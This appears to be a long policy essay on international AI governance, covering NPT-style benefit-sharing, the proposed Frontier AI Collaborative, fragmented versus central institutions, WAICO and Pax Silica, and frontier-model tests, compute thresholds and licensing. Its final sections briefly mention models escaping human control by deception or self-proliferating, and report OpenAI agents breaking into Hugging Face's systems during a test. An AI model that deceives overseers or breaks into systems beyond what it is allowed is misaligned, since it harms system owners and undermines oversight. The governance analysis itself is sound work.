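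The difficulty of measuring knowledge matters because the bargain depends on keeping the gap between leader and laggard steady. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a laggard with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, cite that paper when they warn that sharing could narrow the gap and draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. No single arrangement is likely to suit many laggards at different distances from the leader.

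### The nuclear bargain

The precedent for this exchange is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states without these weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final text of 1968 promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

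Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. Some states were close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers, while most were far enough from it to prefer help with nuclear power. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them.

Historians disagree about how much of this was a trade. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and was willing to share technology with some non-members. There is also evidence that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate about whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to help only countries that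 had joined non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Gibbons found that the prospect of this help persuaded some states to join.

The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to what the lagging country gives up. In 1968 the nuclear powers already had the bomb, and the other states agreed not to acquire it. A country behind in AI would have to let its rival build something new that might leave the lagging country permanently worse off. A small country with little chance of building such a system might agree to that, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States doing so.

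### The Frontier AI Collaborative

A year later Ho and colleagues proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that could share advanced AI. It would buy or develop AI systems with money from its members and from development programmes, then distribute the systems.

The proposed institution's first purpose would be to help people whom companies serve badly. Commercial models may work poorly in their languages or cost too much. Companies may also refuse local developers the deeper access they need, for fear of being copied. The institution would follow the pattern of the vaccine partnership Gavi and the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

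The second purpose, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is to make the competition between states less dangerous. Countries could get the Collaborative's technology in return for regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use. Falling behind would also be less disastrous for any one country if a neutral group had advanced AI. The Collaborative could use its models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, and its experts could study new threats before dangerous systems became common.

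The pattern for sharing access to advanced AI is the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. A member state that accepts and complies with the agency's safeguards can buy fuel from the reserve if its normal supply fails. This gives countries less reason to enrich uranium themselves.

Trager co-wrote both papers, which is a documented link between the bargain and the Collaborative. Ho and colleagues do not cite *The IAEA Solution*, but it was a preliminary draft marked not for citation. The link does not show that the draft produced the design, because the idea of technology in return for restraint was already familiar from the NPT. Ho and colleagues do cite the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on AI. That report proposed an International Digital Democracy Initiative, through which the United States and its allies would fund the spread of AI that respected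 democratic values.

### Useful enough to attract members, safe enough to share

Few governments would accept foreign inspectors in return for a system that only forecasts rainfall, though it would be safe to give to everyone. A system that speeds up chemistry research would be a much better reward, but it could also help someone design a poison. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem. They would restrict the movement of the models' weights and, if necessary, exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, though these are the governments that most need an incentive to behave well.

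The Collaborative could instead keep its models on its own servers and let members use them over the internet. It could then refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Members might still imitate a model by collecting its answers, but they could not copy it directly.

Stafford and Trager mention online access as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing the knowledge behind the technology. Like cash, it would let the gap grow, and the leader could one day switch the service off without fearing a race. Online access contains the danger that sharing knowledge would spread, but it makes the leader's promise less credible and leaves the recipient dependent.

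An independent Collaborative might ease this conflict if it held the models itself, as the IAEA owns the fuel in its bank, because no single leader could then withdraw the service. But a frontier model can be out of date within a year, while reactor fuel keeps its value for many, so the Collaborative would need a constant supply of new models. The leading companies and their governments would decide whether to provide them.

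### What access does for poor countries

Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for development, because people also need electricity, internet connections, training and local businesses that can use the technology. About two billion people have no internet access, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026). The Collaborative would have to pay for much of what is missing, and Ho and colleagues are unsure whether it would do more good than other kinds of aid.

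Price is a barrier too. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a standard ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. They also considered whether a sharing scheme might be unnecessary, because prices were falling and anyone could download good models. Cheaper models weaken the case for subsidising access, but they don't help villages without reliable electricity. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with low-risk applications for health, farming and education. These are sensible first steps, though they would give a government little reason to accept limits on its own AI.

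Strict conditions can also make a country more dependent. A supplier might forbid a recipient to develop competing models or require it to use one company's data centres. If the supplier then withdrew, the recipient could be worse off than before. Dennis and colleagues point out that some governments want the leverage that sharing gives them, while others fear it as coercion.

### Who would set the terms

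Another criticism comes from *AI and Global Governance*, a 2023 review by Veale, Matus and Gorwa, which describes a "paradox of participation" in many programmes for responsible AI. According to *International AI Institutions*, the review criticises "surface-level participation", in which people from the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) take part without the resources or structural reforms that would give them real influence.

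This criticism could apply to the Collaborative. Ho and colleagues want it to consult local businesses, charities and governments about their needs, but they do not say how much power recipients would have over its budget or its conditions for membership. Countries that are unlikely ever to build frontier AI have less bargaining power than states without nuclear weapons had over the NPT. Those states were able to rewrite part of the treaty before signing it because the superpowers needed their signatures.

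The same problem arose with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital-rights organisation, welcomed wording that encouraged donors to help people from developing countries attend. It warned that participation would stay limited without such support, and asked for a part in setting the agenda (CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue*).

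Gabriel and Kasirzadeh approach the matter from moral philosophy. They argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, and give five reasons:

- Some technologies are necessary to secure human rights.
- Sharing would prevent a great loss of well-being and potential.
- It is unfair that life prospects depend so much on place of birth.
- Inventors draw on knowledge and work from all over the world.
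- The rules of the global economy are unjust, and technology can help to correct the results.

Bostrom and his colleagues had relied mainly on the risk that AI imposes on everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this risk only as a further argument, and their view fits poorly with conditional access. If a sick person has a claim to benefit from medical AI, it is hard to justify withholding the technology because that person's government refused an inspection. A fair scheme could share essential services with everyone and attach conditions only to the most powerful systems. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not design such a scheme, though they expect a mixture of open models, free services, state provision and international action.

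### Access schemes in 2026

Governments have made several offers since 2023, most of them small compared with the cost of frontier AI. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI for development in Africa. In 2024, the United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers may spend $1 billion on computing for a single training run by 2027.

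The UN endorsed the general aim in its 2024 Global Digital Compact, which recognised that open AI models can help societies pursue their own priorities. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a report from the United Nations University, finds a gap between that goal and the means of achieving it. The UN does not appear to run anything like the Collaborative.

China listed "shared benefits" among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a new cooperation body aimed at the Global South. The United States has led a coalition called Pax Silica since December 2025, which links its members' supplies of chips, computing power and critical minerals.

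According to Schoemaker, membership of Pax Silica is conditional on geopolitical alignment, whereas Ho and colleagues wanted members to accept rules on AI. No government seems to be offering frontier AI in return for safety commitments. Schoemaker criticises the assumption that countries unlikely ever to host a frontier laboratory can only choose between the rival blocs' approaches.

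## One central organisation or many overlapping ones

By 2026 a government that wanted help with AI could turn to the UN, the American-led Pax Silica or China's new cooperation body. Researchers had asked years earlier whether several organisations would serve the world better than one. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to examine what states would gain and lose by having a central body for AI. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree. Most trade rules come under the WTO, for example, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

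### What older organisations suggest

A central organisation can change behaviour well outside its own field. Governments drafting environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions, and sometimes even discussing them, because they feared a clash with WTO rules. Political scientists call this a chilling effect. Environmental bodies have no comparable authority over one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The protocol was therefore promoting chemicals that climate negotiators wanted to limit, and governments took almost thirty years to resolve the conflict. Cihon and colleagues count political power as an argument for centralisation, but the WTO's power discouraged some environmental protection, so the value of a powerful AI body would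 depend on its rules.

Having many organisations is also expensive, because each holds its own meetings, asks for its own reports and pays its own staff. Lawyers call this "treaty congestion" in environmental law, and it makes agreements harder for countries to negotiate and carry out. AI bodies would also have to compete for scarce machine-learning experts. If campaign groups could not afford to attend every meeting, companies would face less opposition.

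Smaller groups usually reach agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of group size, because the later talks also covered services, intellectual property and the founding of the WTO. Still, a central AI organisation would probably have a long agenda too. Cihon and colleagues expected negotiations on AI to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know much more about the technology than governments do.

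A central body may also be brittle, unable to adapt when circumstances change. The International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to reform who takes part in its work and how it makes rules. Lobbyists also need to win over only one institution. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies undue influence over its response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Having many bodies does not necessarily prevent this, because a rich company, unlike a small charity, can send people to all of them.

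The failure of a prominent AI organisation could also discredit later, better attempts. An organisation that survived but achieved little could block them. A group of separate bodies would fail completely only if all of them failed at once. Expiry dates, regular renegotiation and a structure that lets members add new parts could make a central body less brittle.

Every international agreement must also balance wide membership against strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected opposition in the US Senate, so they let each country make its own pledge and submit to reviews. An American president could join on those terms without the Senate's approval. The concession weakened the agreement for everyone, and American membership still proved temporary. A narrower arrangement can sometimes bring in countries that would refuse a comprehensive one. One proposal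 for military AI was to write separate treaties on testing, liability and the use of autonomous weapons, so that the major powers could accept at least some of them.

When several bodies cover an issue, states can take it to whichever one is most likely to give them the result they want, a tactic called forum shopping. Rich countries resisted discussing intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, and moved it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners and sympathetic governments used the same tactic to ban landmines. When talks under the existing weapons convention stalled, they negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside it. A well-designed central organisation might deter forum shopping, but it might also have prevented the landmine ban.

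Coordination can also work either way. One organisation gives states an obvious place to settle conflicts between rules. Separate bodies can also cooperate, as several did when members of the UN climate convention asked them to reduce emissions in their own fields. The GATT and many smaller trade agreements merged into the WTO, but this took decades. Cihon and colleagues pointed out that rules on compute or data would affect almost every use of AI, which is a reason not to leave them to bodies that each deal with one industry.

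They recommended neither structure. A well-designed organisation covering a coherent set of issues could be better than many small ones, but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would be hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and proposed monitoring whether the separate bodies were filling the gaps. A journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, reached the same conclusions after applying these considerations to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

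The historical cases are useful warnings, but they do not show how much weight each consideration deserves. Someone who fears a sudden catastrophe might accept a brittle organisation if it had real power, while someone who expects many smaller problems would not. Cihon and colleagues also conceded that structure might not be the main problem. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support from the start, which may explain their strength as much as centralisation does.

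### Agencies, committees and existing law

The 2019 proposal by Kemp and colleagues was the main case for central bodies. It would have created three organisations, each the global centre for its own task.

Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant preferred "governance coordinating committees", which would coordinate the work of other bodies. Jelinek and colleagues adapted the idea to the G20 in a 2020 policy brief for the Global Solutions Initiative. They chose the G20 for its influence on international policy, and proposed a permanent committee of national leaders and important non-state representatives. The committee would examine how existing rules fitted together, look for gaps and conflicts, forecast risks, and pass tasks to other organisations, but it would not write new rules. A separate secretariat would give civil society and countries outside the G20 a formal way to contribute.

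This committee would have required governments to give up less sovereignty than an agency would, but the G20 would still have had to become a more formal institution. Jelinek and colleagues expected the largest powers to worry about losing influence and big companies to defend their informal access to the G20. They therefore suggested starting with a voluntary forum, which would require no reform. The G20 does not appear to have created either the committee or the forum. Both would also have depended on other bodies to act on their advice, so any gap in governance that no other body wanted to fill would have remained.

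Martina Kunz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh instead looked to existing international law. Governments had already begun to update the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to cover autonomous vehicles, and the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and labour were starting to consider AI in their own fields. Adapting existing law is the quickest option for problems that resemble old ones, but it works less well for frontier AI. Cihon and colleagues found that international law did not clearly cover high-level machine intelligence. Many existing organisations also lacked the means to enforce rules.

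Some of the same people worked on several of these positions, so the positions were less opposed than they sound. Cihon, Maas and Kemp had signed the 2019 proposal for central agencies, but a year later were undecided about centralisation. Cihon had also argued for global technical standards in 2019. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the proposal for agencies and the study of existing law. A small group of researchers was comparing options and had not settled on one when the debate became public in 2023.

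### Several bodies instead of one

The best-known calls of spring 2023, including OpenAI's, were for a single agency. In July, Ho and colleagues described four model institutions and left open whether each should be new or part of an existing organisation. This was a sensible way to compare functions, but it postponed the question of who would resolve conflicts between them.

The following month, Bremmer and Suleyman were more definite. In *The AI power paradox* they called for at least three separate regimes, because no single tool could deal with every source of risk. In December, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) developed the point in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* by contrasting AI with climate change, where countries can follow different routes to one overriding objective, lower emissions.

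Two of the three regimes, a scientific panel and an arms-control arrangement, had many precursors. The Geotechnology Stability Board was more original. Bremmer and Suleyman took the idea from the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinate their response. The new board would do four main things:

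- pool expertise from national regulators and standards bodies to prevent AI crises or stop them spreading
- deal directly with the largest technology companies, as financial authorities do with banks whose failure would endanger the whole system
- stop those companies from escaping regulation by moving between countries
- remove an extremely dangerous open model from the internet, or direct national authorities to remove it

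The power to remove models goes well beyond what the Financial Stability Board can do, since it is an informal arrangement whose members rely on a memorandum of understanding. Removing a model would also achieve little once people had downloaded it. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves wrote that governments can do little to stop trained models from spreading. The proposed board would be more useful for sharing warnings and organising a response, for which the Financial Stability Board is a much better precedent.

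Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted AI companies to sign agreements alongside governments, with governments keeping a final veto. They thought the rules could have no gaps anywhere, since a single dangerous system could harm everyone. Joining should be easy and leaving hard, and every major AI power should accept all three regimes. This runs into the trade-off between breadth and depth, because Cihon and colleagues had argued that a central organisation would probably have to limit its membership or weaken its rules. Dividing the work among three regimes can ease that trade-off if a country may join one and refuse another, but Bremmer and Suleyman wanted all the major powers in all of them.

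There is no sign that the 2020 analysis influenced their design. Their essay has no references, and the Financial Stability Board is not among the cases that Cihon and colleagues studied.

### The forecast of a regime complex

In March 2024 Klein and Patrick went beyond a preference for several bodies and predicted that AI would be governed this way. Their Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, described four functions for the future arrangement: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing access and benefits, and promoting collective security. They expected governments to create some new institutions, but more often to extend the work of existing ones.

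Klein and Patrick thought a regime complex suited AI because governments could work on several problems at once and vary the membership of each body with its task. A scientific panel might include every country, for example, while a few countries with similar values agreed on strict standards. Governments could also begin with voluntary commitments instead of waiting years for a treaty.

They acknowledged that, with nobody in charge, bodies might duplicate one another's work and leave important tasks undone. Governments that disliked an existing institution could go elsewhere or create a rival. Disagreement among major powers had already badly fragmented the rules for cyberspace. If Western countries formed a group with high standards, China or others could form one of their own, and poorer countries might see the Western rules as another attempt to control them.

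The paper also predicted that a scientific body would come first, because its work was relatively technical. Common standards would take longer, sharing access would cause disputes, and agreement on security would be hardest.

Klein and Patrick cite the 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos in their 193 notes, but not the 2020 paper that Maas wrote with Cihon and Kemp, so Maas's work links their paper to the 2020 one only indirectly. Both papers took the concept of a regime complex from political science and cite Joseph Nye's 2014 study of cyberspace, which could explain their similar conclusions.

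### The bodies that exist in late 2026

More international bodies deal with AI now than in 2020, and none of them has authority over the others. The table lists the ones that matter most to this debate. Governments also cooperate through a network of national safety institutes.

| Body or process | Who takes part | Main work on AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue (2026) | Open to all UN members, companies and civil society | Discussion of policy | None |
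| UN scientific panel (2025) | 40 experts | Reports on the evidence | None |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | UNESCO's member states | Ethical principles | Voluntary |
| AI summits (since 2023) | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and pledges | Voluntary |
| OECD | Mostly rich countries | Principles, data on incidents and company reports | Voluntary |
| G7 | Seven large democracies and the EU | Code of conduct for developers | Voluntary |
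| Council of Europe convention (2024) | European and other states that ratify it | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on its parties |
| AI for Good Global Commission (2026) | About 44 leaders, officials and executives | Access for people who are offline | None |
| Pax Silica (2025) | The United States and its partners | Supply chains for chips, minerals and AI | Non-binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China and other signatories | Access, cooperation and standards | Treaty, not yet in full operation |

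The expectation that fragmentation would persist was correct, and so was the warning about its drawbacks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six meetings in about five weeks. The G7 met in France in mid-June, and Pax Silica met in Washington ten days later. Geneva then hosted the UN dialogue, an ITU summit and a forum on the information society between 6 and 10 July. A week later, China opened an AI conference in Shanghai. Holding three events in Geneva reduced travel, but a two-person delegation could not follow all of them.

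The prediction about breadth and depth has also held up well. UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation in 2021, and China and Russia accepted wording against social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation has no enforcement mechanism, so they gave up little by accepting it. The Council of Europe's convention goes deeper because it binds the countries that ratify it. But negotiators disagreed over whether it should cover private companies, and let each party choose how to deal with them.

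The UN dialogue has the widest membership and the least agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy to follow international human rights law, but the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The main area of agreement was access to the technology. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments in the consultations before the meeting ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

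The summits show how flexible an informal process can be when no permanent organisation controls the agenda. Britain held a "safety" summit in 2023, France an "action" summit in 2025 and India an "impact" summit in 2026. South Korea has also hosted one. The series has therefore survived changes of political mood, but it has also moved away from its original subject, safety. At the French summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

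Having many bodies has not kept companies at a distance. Cihon and colleagues noted that in 2020 leading firms had joined the OECD's expert group but seemed to give UN meetings a lower priority. In 2026 the heads of AI companies had a working lunch with G7 leaders, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic joined the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission. The warning that powerful organisations have the resources to be present everywhere has proved accurate, although attendance does not prove capture of these bodies, and an AI body with no contact with the companies would know very little.

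### Forum shopping: China's new organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN dialogue opened. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

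Cihon and colleagues count creating a new venue as a form of forum shopping, and WAICO fits that description. China already takes part in the UN's work on AI, but it hosts WAICO in Shanghai, and the United States is absent. RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from mainly post-Soviet countries, lists WAICO's functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Other international bodies, including the ITU, already work on standards, so two sets of standards could emerge.

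The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has an ambiguous relationship with the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape global rules outside the UN system. Yet its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

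Less than a year passed between Li's proposal and the signing, which supports the argument that smaller groups can move quickly. Ratification has been slower. China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), but was not yet fully operational. It is too early to know whether it will mainly offer developing countries useful help or draw them into a separate system of standards.

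Other states are making use of the competition. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at its June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Fragmentation may help Kazakhstan, because the two blocs have to compete for its support. But the United States and China have less reason to settle their differences in a common institution while each can gather partners in its own.

### Coordination: the OECD's principles

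The OECD offers a more encouraging example. Its members adopted principles for AI in 2019, and the G20 based its own on them the same year. This extended the principles to China, India and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not to the OECD and had not helped to adopt the originals. The G20 did this without instruction from a central AI organisation, using an existing text that was general enough for all its members to accept.

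The OECD has since taken on work from several international AI initiatives. It absorbed the work of the Global Partnership on AI in 2024. It also collects the reports in which companies explain how they apply the G7's 2023 code of conduct, so the G7, which has no permanent secretariat, did not need to set up an office. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026.

This is the kind of self-organisation that Cihon and colleagues thought possible, but so far it has been limited to principles and voluntary reports. According to Tanner and colleagues, the texts from the G7 leaders' June summit did not mention the process behind the code. Klein and Patrick had suggested that the G7 could create a body to assess how well countries carried out the code, and later spread its standards more widely. The voluntary reports fall well short of that, because companies describe their own conduct.

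Klein and Patrick were right that a scientific body would come first and that security would be the hardest subject. They also foresaw that a rival group might form around China. They expected the main division over standards to be between democracies and authoritarian states, but the United States has since rejected global AI structures that many other democracies support.

That disagreement makes it doubtful that a central organisation would have worked better. Without the United States, it would have lacked authority over many of the leading companies, and American membership would probably have required rules as weak as those of the existing bodies. The most serious gap in late 2026 is that no international body can inspect a frontier AI company without the developer's consent. Merging the existing bodies would not close this gap, because none of them has that power. The UN dialogue is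 the only regular meeting on AI policy open to every government, and its current mandate covers just one more session, in May 2027.

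## Frontier models, capability tests and national safety institutes

Since late 2023, national safety institutes have tested many frontier models before their release, but only with the companies' consent. The institutes and the ideas about regulation that developed around them have fewer precursors in earlier research than most of the ideas debated in 2023. The earlier literature on international institutions contained little about which AI systems a regulator should cover or how it could identify dangerous ones.

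### Which systems to regulate

Most early designs covered either all AI, like the bodies that Kemp and colleagues proposed, or only AGI, like Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's watchdog. A regulator for all AI would have to oversee even low-risk software such as spam filters, while one for AGI, which nobody had built, would have little to do until the danger had arrived.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues proposed a category in between. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could threaten public safety. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model might carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, escape human control by deception, or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The group, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, did not think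 that existing models were this dangerous. But the next generation might be, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

The definition leaves out narrow systems, even harmful ones. Researchers once used a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more specific laws should deal with such programs, because the people who build them intend or at least foresee the harm.

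The closest precursor among the international designs is the red line against uncontrollable AI that Chesterman proposed in 2021. Chesterman also defined the target by its danger, but did not tie it to a particular kind of product. By 2023, writers could point to a few large models from a few companies and say that their successors needed monitoring.

Even then, people disagreed about what "frontier" meant. Two months earlier, Toby Shevlane and colleagues had used the word for models that were close to or beyond the best existing ones and differed from them in scale, design or abilities. Some of Anderljung's co-authors also preferred a definition based on novelty, because a regulator could apply it without first judging how dangerous a model was. The Bletchley Declaration used a version of this definition, covering models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones at the time.

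The term spread partly through shared authors. Five people who worked on *Frontier AI Regulation* also co-wrote the July 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues, which uses the term too.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A capability test gives a model a task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and measures how well it does. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities worth testing, among them cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons, developing other AI systems and self-proliferation, in which a model spreads copies of itself. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the results to decide whether and how a developer could release a model:

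| Result of the risk assessment | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | Release it without special restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines research as well as a person does, without new insights | Release it with careful monitoring, and perhaps reclassify it after a year |
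| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it with safeguards, such as checks on customers |
| Severe risks | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it |

Governments had tested commercial AI before 2023. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency, examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. NIST was measuring how well the systems did a known task, whereas the tests proposed in 2023 look for abilities that the developer may never have intended, preferably before the public can use the system.

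Testing models for dangerous abilities is difficult, and the methods are still immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It also reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggested randomised trials to see whether non-experts could do so with a model's help.

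Righetti's argument that a model's failure on these tests is reassuring holds only if the testers got its best performance. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result considerably, so a model may fail because the testers prompted it poorly. For now, the tests are better at detecting dangerous capabilities than at ruling them out. Miotti and Wasil would avoid this problem by making developers prove that their models are safe, as other high-risk industries must, but they admit that nobody can yet provide such proof.

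### Thresholds of computing power

A regulator must also decide, ideally before training begins, which developers have to run these tests. The usual approach in 2023 was to set a threshold for the number of operations used in training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ as an example. A developer can calculate this number in advance, and one that can pay for such a large run can also afford to comply.

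President Biden used the same number in his executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs to the government. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that in training, the calculation is:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A company would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, consistent with Anderljung and colleagues' estimate of roughly $100 million or more. The two thresholds may match because the White House had read the paper, or because both groups chose a convenient round number above the largest models then known.

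The idea of monitoring compute predates the 2023 proposals. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) described large-scale computing as a possible early warning of who is building highly capable systems. Brundage and colleagues had discussed measuring compute the year before. Neither paper proposed a threshold above which a developer would have legal duties. Such a threshold seems to have been new in 2023.

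Miotti and Wasil soon drafted a treaty with a threshold of 10²¹, and Tolga Bilge drafted another with several thresholds, starting at 10²³.

| Operations | Rule or proposal | What applies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | International regulation |
| 10²³ | Bilge's treaty | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues' certification scheme | The developer needs a licence |
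| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act (2024) | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's treaty | A complete ban |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's order (2023) | Reports to the government |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 (2025) | Duties concerning catastrophic risks and safety incidents |

The proposed treaties are stricter than the laws and would cover more models. Even GPT-3 would exceed the first two thresholds. Governments chose higher thresholds and lighter duties, presumably because they needed legislators and companies to accept them.

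Compute thresholds go out of date quickly, as Ho and colleagues warned. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, above the EU's threshold but far below California's. By 2027 it would be below both. A developer could also publish a model just under the limit and leave someone else to train it further. There is also no agreement on whether to count the compute used to improve a model after its main training, or the compute used to run it.

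Anderljung and colleagues recognized most of these problems. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation, and placing a few restrictions on open models somewhat below it. EU law and Biden's order both let officials revise the threshold, so they can keep it from becoming too outdated if they revise it often enough. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought they might need to do so every couple of months.

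The 10²⁶ threshold has remained more useful for identifying the biggest developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, according to outside estimates, even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada had not trained a model above 10²⁶ by July 2026. But a small training run doesn't guarantee a harmless model, so the threshold works best as a first filter, followed by tests.

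### Licences before training or release

Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one. A release licence would work roughly like the approval of a medicine, with the developer showing that it had met specified safety standards. A development licence might depend on protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Development licences have precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

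The argument for starting oversight before release is that thieves can steal an unreleased model and that companies use their models internally. This argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which a release licence would not have covered.

The licensing proposal was less original than the threshold. The treaty Wilson proposed in 2013 had already provided for halts to dangerous research. Anderljung and colleagues also cite an American poll from January 2022, before ChatGPT, in which 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs. The 2023 paper added an account of what a licence for a general-purpose model might require.

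Anderljung and colleagues also listed reasons for caution about licensing. Licences could strengthen the companies that already have them, regulators might come to depend on those companies' expertise, and governments could abuse the power to decide who may build AI. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and supported licensing only if the risks became severe and milder measures looked inadequate.

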